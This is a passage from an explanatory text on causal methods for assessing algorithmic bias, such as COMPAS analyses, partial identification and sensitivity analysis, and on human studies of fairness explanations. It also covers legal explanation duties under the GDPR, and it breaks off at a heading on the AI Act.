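Plecko and Bareinboim's 2024 analysis of COMPAS found a direct effect of race on the score. Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, also used ProPublica's data but found no direct effect. They learned their diagram from the data with FCI, a causal search algorithm that allows for hidden confounders. Where FCI did not determine an arrow's direction, they chose it using background assumptions, such as that the current charge cannot affect the number of earlier offences.

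| | 2024 analysis | 2025 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | white and non-white | African-American and all others |
| Can race affect the criminal record? | yes | no |
| Can race affect the score directly? | yes | no |
| Hidden confounders | only between race and the listed confounders | allowed more widely |
| Result | significant direct effect on the score | no direct or indirect effect, spurious effect of 23 to 28 points |

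In the 2025 result, the direct and indirect effects are zero regardless of the data, because the diagram contains no chain of arrows from race to the score. The spurious effect must therefore equal the whole gap, which is 25.4 points in the raw data. Its narrow interval of 23 to 28 points doesn't account for the chance that the diagram is wrong, so it is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers' algorithm can average over several diagrams, but they gave it only one.

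The answer also depends on which groups are compared. The 2024 analysis counts Hispanic defendants as non-white, while the 2025 analysis groups them with white defendants. Rho and colleagues concede that comparing Hispanic defendants with everyone else would have given entirely different results. In Berarducci and colleagues' analysis of race and income in the census data, the total effect of changing Caucasian to African-American was −4.0 points, while changing Asian-American to African-American gave +9.2. The average effect over six such pairs was only 0.6 points.

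Rho and colleagues also reduced every variable to two values. A defendant with three earlier offences counts the same as one with thirty, and a score of 5 counts as low, although ProPublica counted it as medium. Categories this coarse can change which arrows FCI finds.

Their diagram assumes that race has no effect on the criminal record, which is hard to believe. It would mean that heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods cannot have contributed to anyone's score by lengthening their record. The paper's own example of a causal diagram has an arrow from race to prior records, with judges' racial bias as the reason. Plečko and Bareinboim also draw offence counts as mediators in their diagram for COMPAS.

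The 2025 diagram has hidden causes that race shares with other variables, instead of an arrow from race. A cause of someone's race must precede their birth, as where their parents lived does. Rho and colleagues' example is the defendant's own postcode, which cannot have caused the defendant's race. If race affects where people live, the path through the postcode is indirect. *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness* (2019) draws a direct path from race to reoffending and explains that it runs through neighbourhood, which the data do not record. A neighbourhood's influence can therefore count as direct, indirect or spurious, depending on who draws the diagram and what the data include.

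An older analysis, *Fair Inference On Outcomes* (2017), also found a direct effect. It assumed that race affects prior convictions and can also affect the outcome directly. It estimated the direct effect at 2.1 on a ratio scale, where 1 means no effect, and called its best guess at Northpointe's model "severely discriminatory". The researchers had neither the formula nor all its inputs, so they measured the effect on their own approximation of the score. Someone with the real formula could determine the direct effect by changing its inputs, without any of these diagrams.

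Under Rho and colleagues' diagram, the COMPAS score meets the definition of counterfactual fairness for race. They argue, however, that a spurious effect on an algorithm's output should still count as unfair, because the algorithm may be inferring something like the postcode and penalising Black defendants for it. The 2024 and 2025 analyses therefore disagree about how race is linked to the score, but both find a problem.

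### Reporting a range instead of a number

When the data and the diagram do not determine an effect, an analyst can report every value consistent with both. Plečko and Bareinboim mention this approach, called partial identification, as a way to relax the assumption that there are no hidden confounders.

Take the earlier loan network, which adds 0.5 to the score for a permanent job. Half of group 0 and 70% of group 1 have one. Besides the direct effect of 5 points, this produced a gap of 10 points, which was all indirect because the example had no confounders. Now suppose that a hidden factor, such as parents' wealth, may be associated with both ethnic group and jobs. Let q be the share of group 0 who would have had permanent jobs if they had belonged to group 1. Then, as changes in the score:

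- indirect effect = 0.5 × (q − 0.5)
- spurious effect = 0.5 × (0.7 − q)

Nobody can observe q. If it could be anything from 0 to 1, the indirect effect could be anything from −25 to +25 points. That range is too wide to be of much use, but assumptions can narrow it. If we explicitly assume that belonging to group 1 never keeps anyone from getting a permanent job, q is at least 0.5 and the indirect effect lies between 0 and 25 points.

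Real problems have too many unknowns for such a short formula, so Rho and colleagues' algorithm samples:

1. Use FCI and background knowledge to choose one or more diagrams.
2. For each diagram, generate thousands of complete causal models that fit the data, including the hidden variables.
3. Calculate the effect in each model.
4. Sort the results and report the middle 95%.

The second step is possible only if each hidden variable takes a finite number of values, and the researchers prove that a finite number is enough. For four yes-or-no variables that share hidden causes, each hidden variable needs 2⁴ + 1 = 17 values. In a test on 50,000 simulated cases, the intervals contained the true direct, indirect and spurious effects.

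The table shows the COMPAS results for the chance of a score above 5, in percentage points. The age row compares defendants over 30 with younger ones, and the sex row compares men with women. The signs of the direct effects are flipped so that the three effects add up to the total.

| | Direct | Indirect | Spurious | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0 | 0 | 23.5 to 27.7 | 25.4 |
| Age | −45.1 to −3.3 | −11.1 to −3.5 | −26.1 to 31.6 | −20.2 |
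| Sex | 0 | −2.0 to 16.6 | −12.8 to 15.2 | 6.3 |

The intervals for sex are consistent with no effect on any path. For age, the paper concludes that being over 30 directly lowers the score, but its other estimates make this less certain. The interval for one version of the direct effect runs from −23.5 to +0.1 points, while the interval for another, averaged over all defendants, is mostly positive, from −0.4 to +9.8.

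The 95% interval also depends partly on how the algorithm generates models, because many of the sampled models fit the data equally well and the algorithm affects how often each one appears. For the same reason, even unlimited data might not narrow the interval to a single value. An auditor who wants the worst case should use the smallest and largest values found, as Rho and colleagues suggest. This requires enough samples to include the extremes, which are rare.

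### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

Sensitivity analysis starts from an ordinary estimate, adds a hidden confounder, and increases its strength until the conclusion fails. *Causal Fairness Under Unobserved Confounding* (Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel, 2023) derives bounds on direct, indirect and spurious effects for a given strength of hidden confounding. The bounds cover cases where the protected attribute shares hidden causes with the output, the mediators or the confounders.

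A number Γ ("gamma") sets the strength. With two groups, it amounts to a limit on how many times more common any hidden trait can be in one group than in the other, among people with the same recorded confounders. Γ = 1 means no hidden confounding, and Γ = 2 lets a trait be twice as common. Applied to the jobs in the loan example, this gives:

| Γ | Possible values of q | Indirect effect (points) | Spurious effect (points) |
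|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 10 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 55% to 80% | 2.5 to 15 | −5 to 7.5 |
| 2 | 40% to 85% | −5 to 17.5 | −7.5 to 15 |
| no limit | 0% to 100% | −25 to 25 | −15 to 35 |

The third row assumes that the traits that keep people out of permanent jobs are twice as common in group 0 as in group 1. Since 30% of group 1 lack permanent jobs, 60% of group 0 would lack them even if they had belonged to group 1, so q would be 40%. The direct effect is 5 points in every row because the bank computes it by running f.

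The indirect effect could be zero once Γ reaches about 1.67. The bank can therefore tell a court that its explanation holds unless some hidden trait that strongly affects employment is at least 1.67 times as common in one group as in the other. An expert on the local labour market can judge whether such a trait is plausible much more easily than whether there are no hidden confounders.

Schröder and colleagues also used their bounds to train neural networks whose effects stay near zero even in the worst case. They simulated data with a known hidden confounder of the direct effect and trained three kinds of network. These are the average bounds over five runs, in percentage points.

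| Training | Direct effect | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 6 to 14 | −25 to −14 |
| Fair if there is no hidden confounding | 5 to 6 | −4 to −2 |
| Fair despite some hidden confounding | 0 to 1 | −2 to −1 |

The second network would have passed a test that ignored hidden confounders, yet it had a direct effect of about 5 points. That figure varied by about 5 points between runs, so the size of the improvement in the last row is uncertain. The researchers also used the networks to predict prison sentences for American drug offenders. The ordinary network predicted much longer sentences for non-white offenders, while the third network predicted similar lengths for both groups. Nobody knows the true effects in the prison data, so this result shows that the method runs on real records but not that its bounds are right.

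Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019) asked in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* how quickly counterfactual fairness breaks down when the diagram is wrong. In one example, they predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades and admission test scores, both of which race affects in the diagram. To make the predictions counterfactually fair, they remove the part of each measure that its causes in the diagram explain, and predict from what is left.

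They then suppose that a hidden factor makes the two leftovers correlated, with correlation p. They refit the causal model, work out what each student's grades and test scores would have been in another racial group, and compare the two predictions:

unfairness = (1/n) Σ (prediction for student i − prediction for student i in another group)²

This should be zero if the original diagram is right. It rose quickly as p increased from zero, then more slowly between about 0.1 and 0.9. It stayed below the figures for two ordinary predictors, one with race and one without, at every value of p. The same was true in a 2014 survey of staff in Britain's National Health Service, where the task was to predict health from satisfaction with the job, managers and organisation.

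This is encouraging for people who build fair predictors, but the comparison is loose. Kilbertus and colleagues scored the ordinary predictors by how far their predictions were from the fair predictor's, not by how much they changed with race. Their hidden factor connects grades with test scores, so the experiment does not cover confounding between race and either of them, which is the kind that moves points between the indirect and spurious effects.

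### Errors in the records

Even if every arrow in the causal diagram is right, the records can still be wrong. In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) looked for three such problems in 14 datasets that researchers commonly use to study fairness.

| Problem | Share of datasets |
|---|---|
| The recorded outcome differs from the one that matters | 69% |
| The data leave out part of the relevant population | 85% |
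| The organisation's other policies affect the outcome | 85% |
| All three | 61% |

Every dataset had at least one of these problems. The researchers then calculated how wrong fairness measures could be as a result. They trained a predictor on the Adult data to satisfy equalised odds, and assumed that up to 5% of recorded incomes were wrong and up to 5% of the population was missing. In the worst case, the violation of equalised odds could be as large as the measure allows. This is because equalised odds compares error rates within small groups, such as women with high incomes, and 5% of the whole population can outnumber such a group.

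Demographic parity was the most robust measure across the datasets because it does not use outcomes. For a bank, the gap in approval rates between groups is therefore a safer starting point than any comparison of scores with repayment.

Assumptions can also narrow the range of possible answers, sometimes to a single value. COMPAS data record arrests or convictions, not crimes, so some people who reoffended appear in the records as if they had not. Suppose that every recorded reoffence is real, and that within each racial group the chance of being caught does not depend on anything that affects the score. The reoffenders who were caught are then a random sample of all reoffenders in their group, so the share of them with low scores is correct for all reoffenders in the group, however many were not caught. If police watch people with long records more closely, the second assumption fails and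 the data give only a range for that share. Fawkes and colleagues warn that unrealistic assumptions give false security, and advise analysts to start with few assumptions and add more one at a time.

The third problem applies to the bank. Suppose it charges group 0 higher interest, and some borrowers default because of the higher payments. The records then show that group 0 repays less often. If the analyst leaves interest rates out of the diagram, this difference, caused by the bank's own rates, counts as a direct effect of ethnic group on repayment. The bank could then cite it to justify lower scores for group 0.

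Fawkes and colleagues add that the protected attribute usually affects who appears in a dataset. COMPAS data contain only people the police arrested, and the Adult data contain only people who do some paid work. If race affects arrests, or sex affects whether a married person has a job, selecting these people creates associations that an ordinary causal diagram cannot represent correctly.

### Putting the assumptions on record

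These warnings easily disappear between the analyst's report and the manager's summary. Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Humility*, proposed a form called a Causal Card to accompany any causal claim about fairness. It has six parts:

- the decision and the exact claim
- the diagram or diagrams behind it
- the assumptions and omissions that matter
- whether the claim survives under plausible alternatives
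- its status: stable, assumption-sensitive or unresolved
- what the organisation did in response

In their example, which again uses the Adult data, they ran three algorithms that learn causal diagrams from data and looked for chains of arrows from race, sex, age and marital status to salary.

| Algorithm | Paths to salary |
|---|---|
| PC | from sex, both directly and through marital status, relationship, type of employer and hours |
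| GES | directly from sex, none from race |
| FCI | only from marital status, with most others unresolved |

No path from any of the four attributes appeared in all three diagrams. An analyst who used only GES might have reported that race does not affect salary, while the card marks the question as assumption-sensitive or unresolved. As Zanna and colleagues note, the three diagrams do not deserve equal weight. In their standard forms, PC and GES assume there are no hidden confounders. FCI does not, so paths may be missing from its diagram because it makes weaker assumptions, rather than because it contradicts the other two.

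The card gives a status to each claim rather than to the diagram as a whole. In the loan example, it would mark "5 points of the gap are direct" as stable, because running the network is enough to establish it. It would mark "10 points are indirect" as assumption-sensitive and list the value of Γ at which the claim fails.

Zanna and colleagues have not tested the cards on managers or auditors, and they give no general rule for which alternative diagrams are plausible. Without such a rule, a bank could make almost any finding of bias look unresolved by adding a far-fetched diagram to the list. They note that an institution may play down uncertainty when it wants to approve a system and stress it when it wants to delay a remedy, so someone outside the bank should help choose the alternatives.

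### Can race or sex be a cause at all?

The share q in the loan example describes imaginary versions of the same applicants who belong to another ethnic group. Some scholars object that this idea makes no sense and that better data could not solve the problem.

In 2019, the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann argued that counterfactual definitions of discrimination treat race as something a person can put on while everything else stays the same. Her article's title refers to a comedy sketch that treats race the same way, in which a bank gives money to Eddie Murphy, made up as a white man, with hardly a question. In her view, race is a social category that consists of a history, a set of meanings and a position in society, so someone without any of these would have no race to discriminate against.

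In 2020, Kohler-Hausmann and the philosopher Lily Hu extended Kohler-Hausmann's earlier argument to causal diagrams of sex. An analyst who draws such a diagram assumes that sex is separate from its effects, so that one arrow can be changed while the rest stay the same. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that many supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social status. If being a woman partly consists of facing certain expectations about suitable subjects and jobs, an arrow from sex to those expectations is a mistake, much like an arrow from being a bachelor to being unmarried. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Andrew Smart argued in 2021 that anyone who uses a counterfactual about a social category must first explain what the category is and what would change with it.

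One reply to this objection is to study perceived race. James Greiner and Donald Rubin proposed in 2011 that researchers ask what would happen if the decision-maker believed the applicant had a different race. This is a well-defined intervention, since a researcher can change the name or photograph on an application. It suits a neural network especially well, because an applicant's ethnic group can affect the network's score only through its inputs, and the bank can change any of those. The objection therefore does not apply to the direct effect on the score.

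Auditors who use names to test for racial discrimination usually regard a name's associations with social class as contamination, because they want the effect of race alone. If Kohler-Hausmann is right, some of those associations are part of what race means, and an auditor who chooses names to remove them may miss part of the discrimination.

Maya Sen and Omar Wasow suggested in 2016 that researchers treat race as a bundle of elements, such as skin colour, dialect and neighbourhood, and study the ones that can change. A bank can do this for each element that its network takes as input. Fawkes and colleagues propose a third option, using the group only as a label and drawing a separate diagram for each group. Arrows from the label then stand for statistical differences, and nobody has to imagine an applicant with another race. However, the analysis no longer shows how an applicant's race affected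 her income.

For the loan network, the bank could then still report that 5 points of the gap arise because the network reads the ethnic group and 10 because fewer people in group 0 have permanent jobs. It could not say how many of those 10 are indirect and how many are spurious. A court that needs to know why fewer people in that group have permanent jobs would have to look at how employers hire, which the bank's records do not cover.

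## Do these explanations help people judge bias?

Even an explanation that rests on the right causal diagram is no use to a loan officer who misreads it. Suppose the bank gives her an explanation of its network and asks her to approve or refuse applicants with the network's help. The explanation could have four different results:

- She feels that the network is fair.
- She understands the network well enough to predict what it will do.
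- She detects a bias that is really there.
- She makes fairer decisions.

In *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2023) reviewed 175 articles that link explanations with fairness. They sorted the claimed benefits into seven kinds, which range from improving people's opinion of a system to helping them correct its unfairness. Evidence for one of these benefits does not establish the others. Many articles did not make clear which kind of fairness they meant or who would benefit, and one described explainability as a capacity to guarantee fairness.

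### Feeling that a system is fair

A customer's opinion of a system depends heavily on whether it decided in her favour. Deck and colleagues cite an experiment in which people tended to call unfavourable decisions unfair whatever explanation came with them. In other experiments, offering an explanation made its source seem more credible, and explanations raised trust even when the scenario presented the model as unfair. If customers rate the bank higher after receiving explanations, that is very weak evidence that its network is fair.

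A lower fairness rating can mean that an explanation is working. The survey mentions research in which people who came to understand a biased distribution rightly rated the system as less fair. Deck and colleagues argue that explanations should aim for accurate perceptions of fairness rather than high ones. A company that wants few complaints has a different incentive. Deck and colleagues cite an experimental study of "denunciatory power", an explanation's capacity to reveal an unfair incident. The study found that companies have a reason to choose the explanation with the least denunciatory power.

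The type of explanation matters too. *Explaining Models* (2019) tested four types on more than 160 online crowd workers. Explanations that showed the outcomes of similar cases helped people notice inconsistent treatment. Explanations that described each feature's influence, as a table of a surrogate's weights does, made people more confident that they understood the model and made the model seem fairer. But no type is best for every purpose. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), Goyal, Baumler and colleagues note that an earlier comparison of four styles, which asked people how just the decisions were, found that no style was clearly best.

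### Visible bias and bias through a proxy

Goyal and colleagues then ran their own experiment to measure whether people noticed a bias and what they did about it. They asked 350 American crowd workers to judge 20 loan applicants each. For every applicant, a model predicted whether the loan would be repaid on time, and the participant made the final prediction. The researchers had added invented genders to real loan records so that men repaid on time more often than women. One version of the model used gender. Another instead used the applicant's university, which was a proxy for gender because some of the universities were women's colleges.

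Both versions predicted on-time repayment for three of every five men and two of every five women. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's was 0.67, well below the 0.8 that American authorities use as a rule of thumb for discrimination. About 60% of the participants also saw a bar chart of how much six of the model's 15 or so features had pushed the prediction up or down. The models were logistic regressions, so the charts showed their real weights for those six features.

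After everyone had judged ten applicants, the researchers told them that the model favoured men. They also told some participants in the university version which universities had mostly female students. Everyone then judged ten more. The table shows the changes in participants' ratings of the model's fairness (from 1 to 5) and in the ratio between women and men in their own decisions. An asterisk marks changes that were not statistically significant.

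| Comparison | Rating, gender version | Ratio, gender version | Rating, university version | Ratio, university version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation, compared with none | −0.89 | −0.13 | +0.11* | −0.10 |
| After hearing of the bias, with explanations | −0.01* | +0.09* | −0.43 | +0.10 |
| After hearing of the bias and the proxy, with explanations | | | −0.66 | +0.16 |
| Explanation and full disclosure, compared with neither | −1.01 | +0.01* | −0.46 | +0.03* |

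When the chart showed gender, people noticed the bias. Their ratings fell by nearly a point, and they were 33 percentage points more likely to give unfairness as a reason for disagreeing with the model. But they also accepted 13 percentage points fewer women than people without a chart did. In the university version, the chart did not help people notice the bias, and they accepted 7 percentage points fewer women.

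The participants' written reasons suggest how this happened. People who saw no chart relied on their own opinions of a university, while some who saw one followed the model and wrote that an applicant from a women's college had not gone to a good college. Goyal and colleagues suggest that explanations helped people rationalise the model's predictions instead of questioning them. They also cite an experiment by other researchers in which explanations made people's decisions less fair, even after they lost access to the model.

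People's decisions were still more equal than the model's in every condition, so having a person in charge helped, but the explanations removed part of that benefit. They also raised accuracy by 2 to 4 percentage points. This gain is misleading because women in the researchers' invented data were less likely to repay on time, so copying the model's bias counted partly as accuracy.

Disclosure undid much of the harm in the university version, where the ratio rose by 0.16 once people knew about both the bias and the proxy. However, people who had the explanation and every disclosure did not make significantly fairer decisions than people who had neither. The disclosure results are less certain than the others because everyone heard about the bias between the two rounds, so some of the change could have come from practice.

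These results count against part of an argument by Mei and colleagues, who hold that a counterfactual explanation lets users decide for themselves whether to trust a decision. They argue that discrimination would be obvious if the reason were a protected attribute, and that the decision would look reasonably sound if the reason were a poor credit history. The gender version of the experiment fits the first claim, but the second is a problem because a decision based on a proxy also looks sound. Goyal and colleagues give the length of a credit history as an example of a proxy for age.

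The bank should therefore tell readers which features are proxies and how strongly each is linked to the protected attribute. In the loan example, it would publish the share of each ethnic group that lives in the penalised district. A causal diagram can also convey this kind of information, because it explicitly shows the link between group and district.

### Fairer decisions without better judgement

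Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, found that decisions can become fairer even when people are no better at spotting mistakes. They asked 600 people to read 14 short biographies and decide, with a model's recommendation for each, whether each one described a professor or a teacher. The model was right about eight. Its six mistakes all followed stereotypes, as it labelled three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors.

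One group of participants saw only the recommendations. The other two also saw LIME's highlights of the words that had influenced the model. The researchers trained two models on different vocabularies, one with words about the job, such as "faculty", and one with words linked to gender, such as "husband" or "engineering". They chose biographies where the two models agreed, so every participant received the same 14 recommendations.

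| Highlighted words | Average fairness rating (1 to 5) | Correct decisions | Gap between women and men in how often people took professors for teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | not asked | 59.5% | 19.3 points |
| About the job | 3.53 | 56.9% | wider than with no highlights |
| Linked to gender | 2.54 | 58.0% | 9.7 points |

The ratings differ by a point even though both models were right and wrong about the same people. An organisation could exploit this. If two surrogates match a bank's network equally well, but one relies on income and the other on postcode, the bank can expect customers to respond better to the first. Customers who see only that surrogate cannot know that the second exists.

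People who rated the model least fair rejected 52% of its recommendations, compared with 31% among those who rated it most fair. In *When Should Humans Override AI?*, Gallaga reports that highlighting gender made people 4.5 percentage points more likely to override a recommendation than highlighting words about the job did. People generally rejected wrong recommendations more often than correct ones, but neither kind of highlighting made them better at telling the two apart. The differences in accuracy in the table could be due to chance.

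The gap still halved when the highlights showed gender, because people's errors shifted from one group to the other. The same can happen at a bank. Suppose that in group A = 0, 100 applicants would repay and 100 would default. The network refuses 40 of those who would repay and 80 of those who would default. In group A = 1, it refuses only 20% of those who would repay. A loan officer who suspects bias reverses half of the refusals in group A = 0 at random. Applicants who would repay now face a 20% chance of refusal in both groups, so that gap has disappeared. However, she has also approved 40 more people who will default, and the number of wrong decisions in group A = 0 has risen from 60 to 80.

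Whether such a shift makes decisions fairer depends on the direction of the model's errors. Schoeffer and colleagues chose recommendations whose errors all followed stereotypes, so a shift against stereotypes tended to narrow the gap. If the errors had gone against stereotypes, the same shift would have widened it. Several of the changes in people's overrides were also only marginally significant.

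Showing people that a model used gender led to fairer decisions in this experiment but less fair ones in the experiment by Goyal and colleagues. The tasks differed, and one experiment compared error rates while the other compared acceptance rates. A bank cannot safely assume that its own staff would react like the participants in either experiment.

### What people make of a causal diagram

Bar charts and highlighted words do not show how a disparity arises. Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, tested FairAware, a tool that comes closer to doing so. This dashboard helps people check whether an algorithm suggests job vacancies fairly. It has four fairness measures, an overall score combining them, and a graph of how seven attributes, such as age and work experience, relate to one another and to a candidate's match with a vacancy. The researchers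 generated 10,000 artificial candidates with known biases. They then asked 35 human resources workers and 35 job seekers to choose an attribute and find the group that the algorithm treated worst on it.

Forty-two of the 70 participants named the right group. Most of the others gave answers too vague to count, such as "gender" instead of "women", and only four named the wrong group. But the dashboard displays each group's scores, so participants could find the answer without knowing what the scores meant. The median result on a test of understanding was 40% before they used the dashboard and 43% afterwards. Neither people's test results nor how well they thought they understood the tool predicted who would find the right group. People who spent longer on the task did better, and so did younger people.

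People judged their own understanding poorly. Their confidence had a correlation of only 0.26 with their test results, but 0.51 with their prior familiarity with fairness measures. That familiarity had no clear relationship with the test results. A bank that asks its managers whether they understood an explanation will therefore mostly learn how familiar it looked to them.

Even specialists can get these measures backwards. FairAware's impact ratio divides a group's rate of suggestions by the most favoured group's rate, so a low value is a sign of discrimination. But when Verheyden and colleagues discuss how users might misread the ratio, they treat a high value as the bad sign, which contradicts their own definition.

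The graph was the least successful part of the dashboard. The researchers built it to help people find which other attributes might have contributed to a bias, but only ten of the 70 participants used it for that. Sixteen named it as the least helpful part. Seven named it as the most helpful, but only two of them had used it for its intended purpose, and another two of them could not interpret it correctly. But five people who said it was hard to interpret answered every question about it correctly.

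The study is only indirect evidence about causal diagrams, because FairAware's graph shows correlations, even though its page is titled "Causal Analysis". A thicker line means a stronger correlation. In the loan example, a graph of this kind would connect ethnic group to the score, although ethnic group is not an input to the network. The correlations alone can't identify the cause of a bias, and someone who believed the page's title could easily blame the wrong attribute.

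Verheyden and colleagues recommend putting short quizzes into such tools. A bank could add one to a decomposition of its disparity. In the loan example where the network reads ethnic group, 5 points of the 15-point gap in scores are direct and 10 are indirect. The bank could ask a manager how much the gap would shrink if the network stopped reading ethnic group. The correct answer is 5 points, and a manager who answers 15 has not understood the explanation. A harder question is how much the gap in approvals would shrink at a threshold of 0.5. It would not shrink at all, because that threshold cancels the direct effect. Plain-language reports such as FAIRMIND's and forms such as the Causal Card could include similar questions.

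### Telling people that they are seeing a surrogate

The experiments on loans and biographies both used logistic regressions, whose weights the researchers could read directly. Schoeffer and colleagues chose theirs so that the explanations would be faithful to the model. Participants did not have to contend with a surrogate whose predictions differed from the model's, or interpret a fidelity figure, so these results are closer to a best case for a bank that uses a neural network.

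Deck and colleagues cite a formal result that a customer who receives a single explanation, and has no other access to the model, cannot detect whether the company has manipulated that explanation. She depends on the company to tell her that the explanation comes from a second model and how often the two models disagree.

An overall fidelity figure could mislead a refused applicant. The earlier surrogate had 95% fidelity, but it approved 70% of the minority, including the 20% whom the network approved. It therefore refused only 30 of every 80 minority applicants whom the network refused. A refused minority applicant who reads "95% faithful" will assume that the explanation almost certainly fits her case, but the chance that the surrogate even reached the same decision is 37.5%. The bank should give her that figure or, better, run the surrogate on her application and tell her whether it reaches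 the same decision.

The loan experiment suggests that specific disclosures work better than general ones. Without an explanation, telling people that the model was biased had no significant effect on anything the researchers measured. When people were also told which universities were linked to women, they rated the model as less fair. Their decisions became slightly less accurate, but not significantly more equal between women and men. A general warning that "this explanation is an approximation" may have as little effect as the general warning about bias, but confirming this would take a direct test. In the dog-breed study by Adebayo and colleagues, a warning alone did not change the median rating of the flawed network.

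Some people will trust a system whatever the bank discloses. After learning that the loan model was biased, one participant wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to". Others tried to act on the disclosure but could not remember which universities were women's colleges. The bank should therefore put the warning next to each decision it applies to, instead of on an introductory page. It also has to be selective about what it discloses. Mei and colleagues point out that too much disclosure can overload people and reduce their trust.

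### Do explanations help everyone equally?

An explanation that is equally faithful for every group can still be more useful to some people than to others. Popoola and Sheppard define epistemic fairness as all groups being equally able to understand explanations and act on them. They argue that similar feature attributions across groups do not guarantee epistemic fairness, and that no existing measure captures it.

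In the FairAware study, HR employees and job seekers did about equally well, although groups of 35 are too small to rule out a moderate difference. However, 16 job seekers reported feeling overwhelmed by the dashboard, compared with two HR employees, though the paper gives the total as 22 rather than 18. In a bank, applicants would probably struggle more than staff, since they have less practice reading such material.

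In the loan experiment, men and women did not differ significantly in how fair they thought the model was or in how equally they treated applicants. Men accepted slightly fewer women, but this could be due to chance. General trust in AI mattered more. People who started with more trust were less likely to notice the bias that came through university, and with explanations alone, they made less equal decisions in both versions. Explanations may therefore offer the least protection to the customers and managers who are most willing to rely on a network.

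All three experiments recruited people online who were fluent in English. About 78% of the participants in the biography experiment were white. These samples provide little evidence about applicants who speak the bank's language poorly, find charts difficult or have good reason to distrust banks. Two people in the FairAware study who said they were not good with numbers gave thoughtful answers but misunderstood some of the measures. A bank can look for such problems by testing its explanations on refused applicants from each ethnic group and comparing the groups' answers to the same questions.

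Even applicants who understand an explanation equally well may not be equally able to use it. Suppose the bank tells refused applicants how much more they would need to earn to get a loan, and the typical answer is £2,000 a year in one group and £6,000 in the other. The second group typically needs a much larger increase in income. Approval rates would not show this difference because they measure only how many applicants got loans, not how close the others came. Deck and colleagues describe research that measures the difference, but also warn that a company can manipulate counterfactual explanations to hide it.

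## Would such an explanation meet legal duties to explain?

An explanation can be easy to understand and still give the wrong reason for a refusal. Suppose the bank uses the network that gives applicants from one district a score of 0.5 and everyone else 0.8, and it refuses scores below 0.6. Its surrogate uses income, debts and age but not postcode. People in the penalised district earn less on average, so the surrogate has learned to predict a refusal for anyone who earns under €30,000. An applicant from the district earns €24,000. The bank refuses her because the network gives her 0.5. The surrogate also predicts a refusal, so the bank tells her that her income was too low.

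The network would still refuse her if the bank raised the income on her application to €40,000, but it would approve her if the bank changed only her postcode. Both models refuse her actual application, so the bank would not discover its mistake by checking that they agree in her case.

Whether the bank has broken the law depends on what kind of information it owes her.

| Law | What the organisation must provide | Status in December 2026 |
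|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR, Article 15 | How the system used this person's data to reach the result | In force |
| EU: AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Unclear for credit scoring until December 2027 |
| US: Equal Credit Opportunity Act | The principal reasons for this refusal | In force, without the guidance on complex models |
| New York City: Local Law 144 | Statistics about groups | In force, for hiring and promotion only |

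### The right to information under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer alone makes a decision that significantly affects them. Its preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of such a decision.

The bank may still have this duty even if an employee signs the refusal. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, an earlier ruling found that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it. That ruling concerned a score that one company supplied to another, so it may not apply to a bank whose loan officers use the bank's own score.

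The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted the right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. When she asked for an explanation, the agency told her it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her suggested her credit standing was very good.

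The Court ruled that she could demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The agency could not meet this duty by sending her a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The system's complexity also did not excuse the agency from explaining.

A bank therefore cannot comply by handing over its network's weights. It has to simplify, which gives it a reason to use a surrogate, but the simpler explanation must still describe what the network did. In the refused-loan example, "your income was too low" is simple but does not comply because it is false.

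The Court also suggested that a national court might accept, as an adequate explanation, a statement of how far different personal data would have led to a different result. For the refused applicant, a true statement of this kind is "with the same income and an address in another district, you would have got the loan". The surrogate's version is "you would have got the loan if you earned €30,000", which the bank can disprove by running its network once with that income.

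A surrogate that did include postcode could meet the duty, provided the bank checked its statements about the applicant against the network. How accurate the surrogate must be is unsettled, because the judgment sets no minimum fidelity. If a network relied mostly on postcode and slightly on income, and the surrogate gave the two equal importance, a court would have to decide whether the surrogate still described the principles "actually applied".

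The ruling in the Austrian dispute comes close to addressing surrogates, because the agency's explanation did not match the assessment that lost the woman her contract. The Court said that if the national court confirmed the mismatch, the agency would have to explain how it had obtained the actual result. That mismatch was visible in the result, but the refused loan applicant has no such clue, because the surrogate and the network both output a refusal.

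The Austrian court had asked whether an explanation must be detailed enough for the recipient to check it, since otherwise a company could provide false information. Its expert had recommended giving the woman the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers. The Court of Justice did not adopt that list.

Instead, it gave regulators and courts a role in checking. If a company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. A country cannot exclude trade secrets from the right of access as a general rule, as Austria had done. Data protection authorities can also demand any information they need for their work, so one could ask for the network's outputs on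 edited applications and discover that income made no difference.

Even a truthful answer under the GDPR might not reveal bias. An applicant told "Your postcode lowered your score" would learn which data mattered in this decision, but not that people from her ethnic group are much more likely to live in the penalised district. Her right under the GDPR covers the use of her own data, so she would have to look for that information elsewhere.

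### Article 86 of the AI Act

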